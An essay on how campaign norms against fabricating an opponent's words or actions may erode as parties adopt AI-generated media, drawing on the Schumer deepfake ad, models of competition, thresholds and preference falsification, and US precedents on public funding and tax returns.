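# How fast campaign norms erode when mainstream parties use AI-generated persuasion

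## What campaign norms are and how their erosion can be measured

Election campaigns follow laws and a larger set of unwritten rules about what a party or candidate may decently do to win votes. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, voices and video on request, has become cheap for campaigns in the past few years, and established parties have begun to use it on voters. Much of that use is office work, but some of it shows the public invented footage of real politicians, and critics say this erodes an old restraint.

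On 17 October 2025 the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republicans to the US Senate, posted a 30-second video of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader there. Schumer grins and repeats "Every day gets better for us" about a government shutdown. He had said this to the politics site Punchbowl News, which published it only as text. The committee made the footage with AI and put "AI GENERATED" in a corner of the screen, according to NPR's *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI* (2025), so a viewer who looked closely could find out that it was fake. Whether the committee broke a rule depends on how the rule is worded, because the video fakes film of an opponent but does not invent his words.

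### Norms, laws and platform rules

A campaign norm is an unwritten rule about what parties and candidates may do to win votes, upheld by expectation and disapproval rather than by courts. *How Constitutional Norms Break Down* (Chafetz and Pozen, 2018) borrows a stricter definition of norms in general from the philosopher Philip Pettit, whose conditions a researcher could check. Under this definition, a rule is a norm in a group if most members follow it, most expect the others to approve of following it or disapprove of breaking it, this expectation helps keep them following it, and everyone is aware of all this.

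A practice that people follow without being expected to is only a habit. Whittington (2021), in *The Role of Norms in Our Constitutional Order*, argues that a routine practice by itself is probably not enough to identify a norm. His example is that recent US presidents have regularly picked Supreme Court nominees who had already served as judges.

Psychologists distinguish descriptive norms, which are what people believe others do, from injunctive norms, which are what people believe others approve or disapprove of. In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) argued for separating the two because they influence people for different reasons, since common behaviour seems sensible while disapproved behaviour risks social penalties.

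Their experiments on littering, which most people condemn, show the two working against each other. In one, a member of the team gave handbills to 358 visitors at an amusement park, who then turned a corner onto a path where the researchers had scattered between zero and sixteen identical handbills. On the clean path, 18% of visitors dropped theirs. With a single handbill on the ground 10% did, and on the most littered paths about 40% did. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but the dip from 18% to 10% could be chance. If the dip is real, one conspicuous breach of a campaign norm may remind people of the rule, while many breaches persuade them that nobody follows it.

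Courts and regulators enforce laws but not norms, and some norms could never become laws. In *Codifying Constitutional Norms*, Gould (2021) expects that US courts would strike down a statute forbidding candidates to lie to the public, because the Constitution protects speech. He also warns that writing a norm into law can implicitly license whatever the law leaves out. Laws on AI-generated election content carry this risk. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) count 26 US states that passed such laws between 2019 and 2025. These laws mostly cover only "materially deceptive" material, so a campaign can obey all of them and still do things that most voters find indecent.

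Platform rules also differ from norms, because a company writes them and applies them to everyone who posts. YouTube attached its "Altered or synthetic content" notice to the Schumer video under its own policy, so the notice doesn't show whether voters, reporters or other Republicans thought the video was fair.

### What counts as erosion

Norm erosion is a lasting weakening of a norm, which shows up as more breaches, fewer penalties for them, or less disapproval. *Political challengers and norm erosion in advanced democracies* (Hinterleitner and Sager, 2022) describes it as a gradual process that starts with a clearly visible violation. The norm survives if the violation stays isolated, but if it sets a precedent, the norm gradually stops influencing what politicians do.

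Chafetz and Pozen use "destruction" only for the open flouting of a norm, as when Franklin Roosevelt ignored the tradition that presidents serve no more than two terms. A law can also displace a norm, as the constitutional amendment on presidential terms did after Roosevelt. They argue that "decomposition" is far more common than destruction. In decomposition, politicians keep presenting their conduct as compliant while they stretch the rule, until it restrains hardly anyone. This is hard to date because nobody wrote the norm down, so there is no original text to compare with today's version.

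The Schumer video fits both descriptions. Joanna Rodriguez, the committee's spokeswoman, told NPR that "These are Chuck Schumer's own words", in effect claiming the committee had followed the rules. On X she told critics to "Adapt & win or pearl clutch & lose", which is closer to dismissing the rules.

This kind of ambiguity helps whoever breaks the norm. Hinterleitner and Sager compared conflicts over norm violations in Austria and Germany and found that verbal condemnation tends to fail when the provocation is ambiguous and the politician behind it can point to a record of acceptable conduct. The politician can then present the condemnation as the real excess. They studied only challenger parties. Established parties have more of a record to point to, so the tactic should work at least as well for them, but that is an inference.

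### Three kinds of campaign AI use

Many uses of AI involve no campaign norm. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2025) collects fifteen tasks that practitioners and journalists had documented and groups them by purpose.

- **Campaign operations** are internal work: drafting emails and speeches, transcribing meetings, planning which doors volunteers should knock on.
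- **Voter outreach** is the use of AI to decide whom to approach and with what message, for example by testing slogans on simulated focus groups or tailoring an advertisement to one person's concerns.
- **Deception** covers uses meant to mislead: convincing fake footage, automated calls in which the caller poses as the candidate or a volunteer, and invented supporters who post online or write to journalists.

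The third group, deception, consists of uses that involve misrepresentation, and the paper's surveys of Americans found the strongest objections to these. Some of the classifications are odd. A lifelike AI character that answers questions on a campaign's website counts as operations, but an AI caller that passes for a volunteer counts as deception.

Four cases are hard to place in the scheme, but a second scheme makes them easier to classify. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) bases this second scheme on interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India, including fact-checkers, journalists and political consultants. It classifies portrayals by whether the use of AI is obvious or hidden, and whether they promote or disparage their subject.

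An authorised AI clone of a party's own candidate can still deceive voters, even if the candidate's consent makes it look harmless. Consent settles only whether the candidate has a complaint. Indian campaigns commissioned holiday greetings in candidates' voices and dubbed their speeches into other languages, uses that Daepp and colleagues class as promotional and hidden. *AI and the Indian Election*, published on Schneier on Security, describes how voters in the 2024 campaign also took phone calls that seemed to come from their local representatives but were AI impersonations. Such calls match the task Jungherr and colleagues list under deception, whoever approved the voice.

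An obvious cartoon is the mildest case if it shows the campaign's own side. Jungherr and colleagues classify funny or fantastical pictures of a campaign's own candidate as operations. Their fifteen tasks include convincing negative deepfakes but not obviously fake depictions that ridicule a rival. This is a gap because such ridicule is common. Daepp and colleagues call it a "deep roast" and treat it as persuasion without deceit.

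On 21 January 2024 Muthuvel Karunanidhi, a former head of government of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu who died in 2018, appeared in a deepfake video at a conference of his party's youth wing. The party had authorised the video. No one in the hall can have thought he was alive, so in terms of deceit the case is close to the cartoon. But the AI-made Karunanidhi also attacked the national government over the state's share of funds, according to The Nation Thailand's *Deepfake videos and images grow ahead of Indian polls, stirring unease* (2024). He could not have agreed to that, and it is an open question whether a party may use a dead leader's authority in a current dispute.

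The remaining case is the labelled deepfake of an opponent, as in the Schumer video. (A deepfake usually means realistic synthetic media showing a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do, but Daepp and colleagues use the word only for portrayals that are both hostile and covert.) Jungherr and colleagues describe deceptive deepfakes as undeclared, so a label should take the video out of that category, but whether it does depends on who notices the label. Hany Farid, who studies manipulated media at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that the mark was not a clear disclosure for people scrolling quickly through their feeds. He added that the committee could have printed the quotation over a photograph. The video is most fairly classed as deception with a partial excuse, and decomposition works through partial excuses.

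### Four measures of speed

To ask how fast a norm erodes is to ask about several clocks.

| Measure | What it times | Data required |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | How soon a party's first use becomes routine | A dated record of everything the party puts out, with and without AI |
| Imitation | How soon rivals copy it | Dates of first use for every competitor, by kind of use, and evidence that one prompted another |
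| Sanction | How soon penalties fade | A list of comparable breaches and the cost that followed each: lost votes, criticism from allies, removal, a fine, expulsion |
| Acceptance | How soon the public stops objecting | The same survey questions, put to similar samples year after year |

Adoption looks like the easiest of these to measure. Gueorguieva and colleagues collected website text, emails, and posts and images from X for 12,977 candidates for US office between 2023 and 2025 and ran detection software on them. Detectable AI content rose during those years, often without disclosure. Any similar study would face the same obstacles. Their text detector cannot assess passages under 70 tokens (around fifty words), which excludes many social media posts, and detectors of this kind sometimes flag human writing. Spending records are a poor substitute because candidates may report AI software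 together with other tools, and free software does not appear in the records. Even a perfect text detector would mostly find AI drafting, which belongs to operations, so a steep rise in detected text is weak evidence about deepfakes.

It is hard to show that one party imitated another. When two parties take up the same technique within weeks, one may have copied the other, or both may have received the same new tool. The news site NOTUS, in its report on the Schumer video, noted that OpenAI had released a model for cheap, realistic video only the month before. It also mentioned AI content from Democrats, including a video in which Andrew Cuomo, then running for mayor of New York, appeared as a deepfake of himself in various jobs. That video should not count as a reply in kind to a fake of an opponent, because it depicted Cuomo himself. Imitation means that a rival later uses the technique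 in the same way, ideally with someone in the rival campaign admitting the connection.

Records of sanctions are patchy because most penalties for breaking an unwritten rule are informal. Criticism from a politician's own side is the most informative, since opponents will object to nearly anything. Reporters at two right-leaning publications, the *Washington Free Beacon* and the *Washington Examiner*, publicly criticised the Schumer video, and a researcher could count how many people on that side object to the fifth or fiftieth video of its type. A lack of criticism can mean that people have stopped minding or that they never saw the video.

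Surveys of acceptance need above all to be repeated, because a single survey shows the level of acceptance but not how fast it is changing. In April 2024, Jungherr and colleagues asked a representative US sample how far they agreed that a given use of AI "is not how political campaigns should act". They recommend repeating such surveys to catch shifting baselines. Their question measures respondents' personal beliefs, which can differ from injunctive norms. In research recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), every landlord interviewed would rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would. A survey of campaign norms should therefore also ask what respondents think most other voters, or most candidates, would condemn.

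### Why rising use is not proof

Adoption, copying by rivals, penalties and public disapproval can change at different speeds because they depend on different people. A campaign manager can adopt a tool in an afternoon. Rivals can copy it only when they have a contest to fight and some reason to think it works. Penalties depend on journalists and party colleagues, who tire of a story or find the next breach less newsworthy. Public disapproval may outlast the other changes. Jungherr and colleagues found that people who objected to deceptive AI did not judge the party responsible less favourably. But disapproval may also collapse quickly. The Encyclopedia notes that old patterns of behaviour often end abruptly, as when smoking in public without asking became unacceptable.

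A rising count of AI material does not prove that a norm has eroded. Much of the rise may be drafting and transcription, which break no real campaign norm. People can also still feel bound by a norm while breaches of it increase. The Encyclopedia cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who took to hunting alone so that nobody could expect them to share the catch. This makes sense only if they still recognized a duty to share. Some of the Indian creators whom Daepp and colleagues interviewed made their use of AI obvious because they feared lawsuits and the loss of their reputations. The threat of punishment was shaping how synthetic media looked even as more of it reached voters.

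Measuring erosion also requires a baseline. The lack of realistic AI video of opponents before the tools existed cannot provide one, because campaigns had no means of making it. The norm that might erode is the older one against fabricating what an opponent said or did, and researchers have to estimate its strength before AI from the history of doctored photographs, misleading edits and false quotations.

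## Theories of how one party's breach spreads to others

When one party breaks the rule against fabricating what an opponent said or did, its rivals may copy the tactic because they lose ground by holding back, because enough others already use it, or because they conclude from the mild reaction to the first breach that people care less about the rule than everyone had assumed. Social scientists developed these theories to explain other subjects, mainly hockey helmets, riots and revolutions, so they need some adapting to apply to campaigns.

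### Competition

Few professional hockey players wore helmets in 1969, when a blow from a stick injured the brain of Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins. One player told *Newsweek* that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he didn't because "the other guys don't", and that nobody would mind if the league made helmets compulsory. Another, Don Awrey, vowed to start wearing one whatever anybody said, but did not. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, by the economist Schelling (1973), discusses this story and then the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if both had chosen otherwise.

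A campaign version needs two numbers. Suppose a fake video of an opponent wins g points of the vote from that opponent and costs c points in reputation, as voters who dislike it drift away. If both campaigns use fakes, the gains cancel and each is left with the cost. With g at 3 and c at 1, the results in points are:

| Choices | Campaign A | Campaign B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither uses a fake | 0 | 0 |
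| Only A uses one | +2 | −3 |
| Only B uses one | −3 | +2 |
| Both use one | −1 | −1 |

Whatever B does, A does better by using the fake. If B holds back, A gets +2 instead of 0, and if B goes ahead, A gets −1 instead of −3. B faces the same payoffs, so both use fakes and both finish a point down, although each would have preferred the top row. This happens whenever g exceeds c, so a fake with g = 1.1 and c = 1 spreads as surely as one with g = 10. Survey results from Jungherr and colleagues suggest that c may be small for AI.

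In the bottom row, the gap between the two campaigns doesn't change if the voters each side loses stay at home. Parties that care only about winning then have no reason to sign a pledge. Mutual restraint appeals only to parties that also value turnout, seats or their standing after the election.

With more than two parties, a pledge can work even if some don't join. Schelling used k for the size of the smallest group whose members are better off holding back than if no one did, even though the rest carry on. Suppose there are ten parties, and each one that uses fakes loses one point but takes three, spread evenly, from the other nine. If all ten use fakes, each ends up a point down. If eight hold back, each of them loses only two-thirds of a point to the two users. If seven hold back, each loses a full point, which is no better than universal use, so k is eight. But when eight hold back,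 the two users each gain about 1.7 points, and any of the eight would do better by joining them.

The answer changes if voters reward abstention, so that r points move from a campaign that uses a fake to a rival that does not. A campaign then gains from being the only one to use a fake only if g is greater than c plus r. With g at 3, c at 1 and r at 2.5, a lone user ends half a point down (3 − 1 − 2.5). The rival that held back loses 3 and recovers 2.5, so it also ends half a point down, which is better than the full point it would lose by retaliating. Restraint is now each side's best choice whatever the other does. In this example, that is true once r exceeds 2 points.

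Voters sometimes reward a candidate who stays out of a fight, though the evidence concerns ordinary attacks, not fakes. Galasso, Nannicini and Nunnari, in *Positive Spillovers from Negative Campaigning* (2023), ran a field experiment in the 2015 mayoral election in Cava de' Tirreni, a town in southern Italy. Volunteers for one challenger took a positive message to a third of the 55 precincts, an attack on the incumbent to another third, and neither to the rest. The attack raised the vote share of the other main challenger, who took no part in it, by 3.7 points. In an online experiment with an invented election, the uninvolved candidate gained 17.1 points, while the attacker lost support and the target's support hardly changed. The smaller figure is the better guide because real voters have loyalties that the invented election left out.

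The reward went to a candidate who was not involved in the attack. The target, who has to decide whether to hit back, gained almost nothing by holding off. In the two-candidate version of the online experiment, the attacker was still penalized, but less. Two-party systems therefore seem to offer weaker protection against one party's breach spreading.

Galasso and colleagues also cite earlier research in which voters were likelier to punish a candidate who attacked first than one who answered an attack. This difference changes the dilemma. Suppose the first party to use a fake loses 4 points to voter backlash and any party that follows loses 1, with g still at 3. No party gains by starting, but once one does, a rival that answers ends 1 point down and a rival that refrains ends 3 down, so the rival answers. Both general restraint and general use can then last indefinitely, and a single reckless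 or mistaken campaign is enough to move a country from restraint to general use.

Research on ordinary attacks is the best guide to which campaign is likely to use a fake first. *Modeling Negative Campaigning* (Skaperdas and Grofman, 1995) predicts that the front-runner in a two-candidate race attacks less than the opponent, and that a candidate running a distant third doesn't attack at all. *Negative Campaigning in a Probabilistic Voting Model* (Brueckner and Lee, 2013) instead predicts more attacks from the more centrist candidate, who gains little by looking still more moderate but a good deal by making an opponent look more extreme. Brueckner and Lee acknowledge that no existing study of real campaigns bears directly on this. The research that Galasso and colleagues review fits Skaperdas and Grofman's model better, since it finds that candidates tend to go negative when they trail in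 the polls, have less money, face an incumbent or are in a close race. The first to use a fake is therefore most likely to be an established challenger running a close second. That may not hold everywhere, since *Going Negative in Comparative Perspective*, which draws on advertisements from Brazil, Colombia and Mexico, finds that strategy also depends on the electoral system and on how settled the parties are.

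Competition should spread breaches quickly, because a campaign only has to believe that g exceeds c and doesn't need to wait for others. A cheap new tool can bring many campaigns to that belief at once, even if it is wrong. A Polarization Research Lab review of research on attack advertising reports that 69% of the $2.1 billion spent on US political advertising in the 2022 midterms went on attack ads, although most studies find them an ineffective way to win.

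### Thresholds

Schelling kept his analysis simple by giving everyone the same payoffs. The sociologist Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, let people differ by giving each person a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person does. In a riot, the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows, so a cautious person joins late and a reckless one, with a threshold of zero, starts it. The comparable risk for a campaign is that reporters single it out, which is less likely once several rivals have done the same thing.

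If F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) is the share who have acted by time t, then the share who have acted one step later is F(r(t)). The spread stops when the two are equal, because nobody left has seen enough others act. Here are three sets of ten campaigns, with each campaign's threshold given as the number of others that must have used fakes before it does:

| Thresholds | What happens | Final number using fakes |
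|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | Each campaign's move brings in the next | 10 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | One campaign starts, and every other is waiting for at least two | 1 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | Four campaigns act, and every other is waiting for at least five | 4 |

The second and third sets each differ from the first in one campaign, whose threshold is higher by one. The average threshold rises from 4.5 to 4.6, and the number of campaigns that breach the norm falls from ten to one in the second set and to four in the third. Lowering one of the 2s in the second set to 1 would let the breach spread to all ten campaigns.

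Granovetter compares two almost identical crowds of a hundred people in a square, one that riots in full and one that stops after a single person. He remarks that newspapers would describe the first as the work of radicals and the second as a lone troublemaker watched by solid citizens. Countries are easy to misread in the same way. If AI-generated attacks spread through one party system and stall in another, politicians in the first are not necessarily less scrupulous, because chance alone can produce the difference. If each party had an independent one-in-ten chance of being willing to start unprompted, about 35% of ten-party contests (0.9 to the tenth power) would contain no such party.

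Sudden jumps can also occur with less artificial sets of thresholds. Granovetter distributed a hundred thresholds in a bell curve around an average of 25. As he widened the curve, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly a hundred when the standard deviation passed roughly 12.2.

Real people don't follow thresholds exactly, and Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, reran the model with a small chance that anyone acts too early or fails to act. This made outcomes easier to predict, though they had expected the opposite. In simulated groups of a hundred near the critical point, three-quarters of cascades stalled when everyone followed the rule exactly. With occasional errors, cascades eventually reached everyone, because someone acting too early brought the total up to the next threshold. In the third row of the table,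 an aide who posts a fake without permission would have the same effect. Five campaigns would then have acted, so the two with a threshold of five would join, and the rest would follow.

Groups of ten stayed hard to predict even with errors. National contests involve about ten parties or fewer, so theory is little help in forecasting any one of them. The thousands of candidates who run for lesser offices in a US election year are closer to the large groups, where a stalled practice is more likely to resume.

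Macy and Evtushenko distinguish thresholds based on the number of others who have acted from thresholds based on their share, where those who abstain discourage action. One breach is 100% of a party's rivals in a two-party race but 11% in a ten-party race, where eight visible abstainers may still keep hesitant parties from following. Granovetter lets friends count for more than strangers. In his example, a person with a threshold of 50% stays out when 48 people in a crowd of 100 are rioting, but joins if 15 of the 20 people he knows there are rioting and each friend counts double. Campaigns that share consultants, or belong to the same international family of parties, probably give each other's conduct extra weight in the same way.

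The pace depends on how long parties take to respond to each other's breaches. Campaigns that follow each other's feeds daily could go through ten rounds of responses in a few weeks, whereas parties that review their rivals' tactics only after each election might need decades. The campaign with the most to gain or the least to lose breaks the norm first, but knowing which campaign that is does little to predict whether the breach will spread. It is more useful to know how readily the next most willing campaign would follow.

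Campaigns may also adopt a tool at the same time without influencing one another. Granovetter borrows an example from the sociologist Max Weber, in which people on a street all open their umbrellas because it has started to rain. Cheap video software may affect campaigns in the same way. If most would adopt it whatever the others did, the threshold model does not explain its spread, and a burst of synthetic video after a product launch is not evidence of copying.

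### Hidden opinion and sudden collapse

Granovetter takes people's preferences as given and assumes that they can see what others do. The economist Kuran, in *Sparks and Prairie Fires* (1989), started from the fact that people often can't see what others think. He used this to explain why revolutions that look inevitable afterwards surprise everyone at the time. He argued that people who dislike a government hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak, which keeps the opposition looking weak.

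*Streets and Crowds in (Post-) Communist Romania* explains the calculation behind this. Speaking out has an external cost, which falls as public opposition grows. Keeping quiet has an internal cost, the strain of suppressing one's own view, which is greater for people who feel more strongly. Each person speaks out when the external cost drops below the internal one. A small surge of dissent therefore prompts the people closest to that point to speak out, which lowers the external cost for others, and support that seemed solid can collapse. In *Now out of Never*, his 1991 article on the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, Kuran adds that citizens who hid their dislike misled both their rulers and themselves about the chances of an uprising.

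Campaign norms could likewise rest on a mistaken belief about what others think. Strategists in every party might have no private objection to fabricated footage but condemn it in public because each believes the others sincerely object. If they all expect a fake to gain 3 points but lose 4, nobody tries it. If a prominent party then uses one, a few commentators complain, and its poll numbers slip by only 1 point, all its rivals learn at once that they overestimated the penalty. In a threshold cascade, by contrast, campaigns start using fakes one after another.

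The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account of norms in *The Grammar of Society* (2006) helps explain why a single breach can have a large effect. She argues that people follow a social norm on condition that they expect most others to follow it and believe that most others think they should. An unpunished breach damages both expectations, so the norm can weaken even if everyone still believes that fakes are wrong.

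*Social Norms and Social Roles* (Sunstein, 1996) supplied the terms that many writers now use. A norm bandwagon starts when rejecting an old norm becomes easier and more and more people do it, until a tipping point at which those who keep to the norm meet disapproval. A norm cascade is a rapid shift towards a new norm, and norm entrepreneurs are people who try to bring such shifts about. The Republican committee's spokeswoman was acting as a norm entrepreneur when she mocked critics of the Schumer video, since her taunt made restraint look like a weakness.

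If this mechanism is at work, a norm will change little for years and then collapse within one campaign. Surveys would give little warning, because respondents also give the answers they think are proper. Collapse should still be uncommon, because it requires both widespread pretence and an event that exposes it. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse* (2019), which tested Kuran's theory in computer simulations, likewise treats political cascades as possible but rare. The first to break the norm has to be someone everyone is watching, because if nobody objects to an obscure candidate's fake, it may be only that nobody saw it. This suggests that the first breach will come from a leading party, preferably one secure enough not to fear the reaction, whereas the competition model suggests a party that is behind.

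### Elite cues

Besides revealing opinions that people already held, a breach can change them. An elite cue is a signal from a political leader or party that followers use to decide what to think or what is acceptable. A party sends one when it uses a fake and then defends it.

John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) argues that most people form opinions from the messages that reach them from politicians and the press. People who follow politics closely receive more of these messages, but are also better at recognising and rejecting those from the other side. The effect of following politics closely therefore depends on whether leaders agree. In 1964, when leaders of both US parties backed the war in Vietnam, better-informed Americans were more likely to support it, whether they were liberal or conservative. By 1970 the leaders had split, and the best-informed liberals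 and conservatives disagreed most.

Gabriel Lenz's *Follow the Leader?* (2012) addressed the old objection that voters may agree with their party's leaders because they chose the party for its views. Lenz used surveys with repeated interviews of the same people to see whether the agreement or the support came first. He found that voters seldom switched to a politician who shared their opinion on a policy. Far more often, they adopted the opinion of a politician they already preferred. They did judge politicians on performance, such as the state of the economy.

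For campaign norms, this implies a quick change on one side only. Supporters of the offending party who disliked fakes in general would begin to excuse this one within days of hearing the party's defence, starting with those who pay most attention. Supporters of the other party would object more than before until their own leaders did the same thing. On this account, a first mover matters if it is a popular leader with loyal followers, whatever the polls show. However, Zaller and Lenz studied opinions about policy, and people may hold more firmly to their views of what is decent. Researchers have since tested this question in experiments.

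A norm's chance of recovery depends partly on whether the breach changed people's opinions or revealed ones they already held. Tolerance that people learned from a leader may fade when the leader goes or changes position. If hardly anyone believed in the norm before the breach, there is little support to restore.

### When a breach strengthens the norm

People may hide objections as well as indifference. In *The Social Science Behind How Change Happens*, Sunstein (2019) recalls seeing an older professor at Columbia Law School stroke a student's hair in the late 1980s. When Sunstein told the student that this was inappropriate, she said it was fine. Half an hour later she came to his office in tears and said that the professor did it all the time. She had objected all along, but the prevailing norm had kept her from saying so.

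If voters and party colleagues dislike fakes more than they publicly admit, a breach brings that dislike into the open. For example, several rivals might be planning a fake because they expect it to lose them 2 points and gain them 3. If the first party to use one loses 5 points instead of 2, the others drop their plans, and the norm is safer than before the breach because everyone has seen the penalty. The sociologist Émile Durkheim argued similarly in the 1890s that punishing crime matters mainly because it reaffirms what a community believes.

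Some evidence comes from another of Cialdini's littering experiments, which Sunstein describes in *Social Norms and Social Roles*. Researchers put flyers under windscreen wipers, and some drivers, on the way to their cars, passed a person who picked a fast-food bag off the street and put it in a bin. Almost none of those who noticed the flyers threw them on the ground, compared with more than a third of drivers who saw no such example. Seeing someone correct a breach apparently strengthened the norm more than seeing no breach at all. However, littering gained drivers only a little convenience, whereas a campaign that gives up a fake may lose votes.

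Whether a breach spreads probably depends on who objects. If only the victim's party complains, each party's supporters should side with their own leaders, as Zaller found when leaders are divided. Condemnation from the offender's own colleagues is harder to dismiss and gives all voters the same cue. It also works better against a clear breach than an ambiguous one, as Hinterleitner and Sager found in Austria and Germany.

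An early response may also need to persuade only one campaign, while one that arrives after four or five have joined in must persuade many more. In the example with ten campaigns, the practice spread to all of them when the second campaign needed to see one other campaign do it first, and stopped at the first campaign when the second needed to see two. In that example, a rebuke that made the second campaign wait for one more example would be enough to stop the spread.

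## How fast earlier campaign norms fell

Past American presidential campaigns give some idea of how long one campaign waits before copying another's breach of a norm. Nominees once paid for the general election with public money, published their tax returns, and appeared on television only to make speeches. The date of each breach is known, and the rival party's response ranged from copying it within weeks to not copying it at all.

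### Public money for the general election

Since 1976 the US government has offered each major-party nominee a grant for the general election. A nominee who takes it may spend no more than the grant plus $50,000 of personal funds, and may not accept private contributions, according to *Public funding of presidential elections* by the Federal Election Commission, which runs the scheme. The Supreme Court upheld these limits in 1976 because candidates accept them voluntarily. Both nominees took the grant in all eight elections from 1976 to 2004. A companion scheme, which also had spending limits, matched small donations during the primaries for each party's nomination. The Congressional Research Service's *Public Financing of Presidential Campaigns* (2014) traces how nominees left both schemes.

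| Election | Matching funds in the primaries | Grant for the general election |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 to 1996 | Both nominees accepted | Both accepted |
| 2000 | Al Gore accepted, George W. Bush declined | Both accepted |
| 2004 | Both declined | Both accepted |
| 2008 | Both declined | John McCain accepted, Barack Obama declined |
| 2012 onwards | Both declined | Both declined |

The same thing happened twice. One nominee left alone, and at the next election both stayed out.

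In February 2007 Obama asked the FEC whether he could raise private donations and return them later, so that he and the Republican nominee could agree to use only public money. McCain's campaign accepted the idea within weeks. That November Obama answered "Yes" when asked in a questionnaire whether he would take public funding if his opponents did. These dates come from *A Timeline Of Reversal* (2008), a partisan McCain campaign document made up largely of press quotations. By early June 2008 Obama was demanding that McCain also curb spending by the Republican National Committee, and said, "I won't disarm unilaterally." On 19 June, despite his earlier promise, he declined the public grant. His excuse, in *Video Message to Supporters* (2008), was that the system was "broken" and that his opponents had become "masters at gaming" it. He also said there that he still supported public financing,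 which fits what Chafetz and Pozen call decomposition.

Obama faced only a small penalty for rejecting public funding. Joan Claybrook, president of the consumer group Public Citizen, said that day in *Obama's Broken Promise on Public Funding of Elections Is Disappointment* (2008) that the group was "deeply disappointed", and called on him to champion repairs to the system. The next day Roll Call's *Obama Rejects Public Funding, Public Yawns* (2008) reported a Rasmussen poll in which 16% of Americans called the issue "very important". On 28 October, a week before the vote, Gallup's *Campaign Financing Appears to Be Non-Issue for Voters* found that most Americans were unsure what either candidate had decided. When interviewers told them, 18% said it made them feel less favourable to Obama and 8% more favourable. Some of the 18% must already have been McCain supporters, so the share of voters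 Obama lost was probably much smaller.

Obama may have broken a norm that politicians, reform groups and editorial writers held but most voters did not share. More than a year earlier, Gallup's *Americans Prefer Presidential Candidates to Forgo Public Funding* (2007) found that 56% of the public wanted candidates to refuse public money and 39% wanted them to take it. Only graduates favoured taking it. Taxpayer participation also fell. Taxpayers finance the scheme by ticking a box on their tax form, at no cost to themselves, and the share who ticked it dropped from 28.7% in 1980 to about 6% by the early 2010s.

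The breach did change public opinion in one way, by dividing it along party lines. In 2007 Republicans and Democrats hardly differed on whether candidates should take the money. By October 2008 Democrats, whose party had generally supported spending limits, opposed them by 54% to 42%, while Republicans favoured them by 64% to 33%. Gallup asked different questions in the two polls, so the size of the shift is unknown, but Lenz's work on voters who follow their leaders would predict such a shift.

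A change in the law does not explain the collapse, because Congress had left the scheme essentially unchanged since 1974. The House voted twice in 2011 to abolish it, but the nominees had already begun to leave, and the grant was still available in 2024, at $123.5 million.

Money explains more of the norm's fall. The public grant rose only with inflation, from $21.8 million in 1976 to $84.1 million in 2008, and Obama had found a cheap way to raise far more online. He said 90% of his donations in February 2008 came over the internet. He raised $745.7 million for the primaries and general election combined, according to the FEC's *2008 Presidential Campaign Financial Activity Summarized* (2009).

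The effect of imitation is harder to separate from that of fundraising ability because, as the Congressional Research Service points out, a candidate's choice depends partly on what the opponent will do. McCain knew in June 2008 that Obama had refused the public grant, and he still took it. Gallup doubted that he would have done so if he could have raised as much as Obama. A rival's breach was apparently not enough to make a candidate follow unless the candidate also had the donors. The candidates who still use public funding fit this reading. In the 2024 race, the FEC approved about $1 million in matching funds for former Vice President Mike Pence, whose bid for the Republican nomination failed.

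### Tax returns

The custom of publishing tax returns, which no law required, began in late 1973, when Richard Nixon gave reporters four years of returns after a scandal over a leak about his taxes. *Voluntary Tax Return Disclosure by U.S. Presidents*, the historian Joseph Thorndike's testimony to a House subcommittee, reports that every major-party nominee from 1980 to 2012 released at least one complete return (Thorndike, 2019). The number ranged from Ronald Reagan's one in 1980 to Bob Dole's thirty in 1996.

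Several people tried to avoid releasing their tax returns but yielded to pressure, at least in part. Reagan resisted until August 1980. George H. W. Bush withheld his returns for three years as vice president, saying that the terms of his blind trust prevented their release, then published them when he ran for re-election in 1984. The husband of Geraldine Ferraro, the Democratic candidate for vice president that year, gave way in part, as did John Kerry's wife in 2004. Mitt Romney released a second return in September 2012 after months of criticism.

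The norm that candidates publish their tax returns was meanwhile loosening. In the 2016 primaries Marco Rubio, Ted Cruz and John Kasich published little more than Form 1040, the main tax form, without its attachments. Thorndike notes that if Nixon had done the same, nobody could have found the improper deductions that accounted for much of the $476,451 he owed.

Donald Trump released no tax returns. In May 2016 he said "there's nothing to learn from them", and a day later he said he would publish them when the tax authorities finished an audit, according to The Week's *Richard Nixon's tax returns were being audited, like Donald Trump's* (2016). The audit was a weak excuse, because Nixon had released his returns during one, and every president from Jimmy Carter to Barack Obama published returns even though the tax agency's own rules have required it to audit sitting presidents every year since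 1977.

In August 2016, voters said by 74% to 21% that Trump should release his tax returns, and Republicans agreed by 62% to 31% (Quinnipiac University, 2016). He refused and still won in November, though nobody can say how many votes the refusal lost him.

Republican voters then changed their minds. In 2017, 77% of them told CBS News that Trump did not need to release his tax returns. The Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans still want to see Trump release his tax returns* reported a Quinnipiac poll, taken during his presidency, in which Republicans opposed release by 51% to 30% and Democrats favoured it by 91% to 5%. Opinion among the public as a whole changed more slowly. The National Interest's *How Will Donald Trump's Tax Returns Affect the 2020 Elections?* compares two Economist/YouGov polls that asked an identical question. Support for release fell from 67% in the summer of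 2016 to 54% in July 2020.

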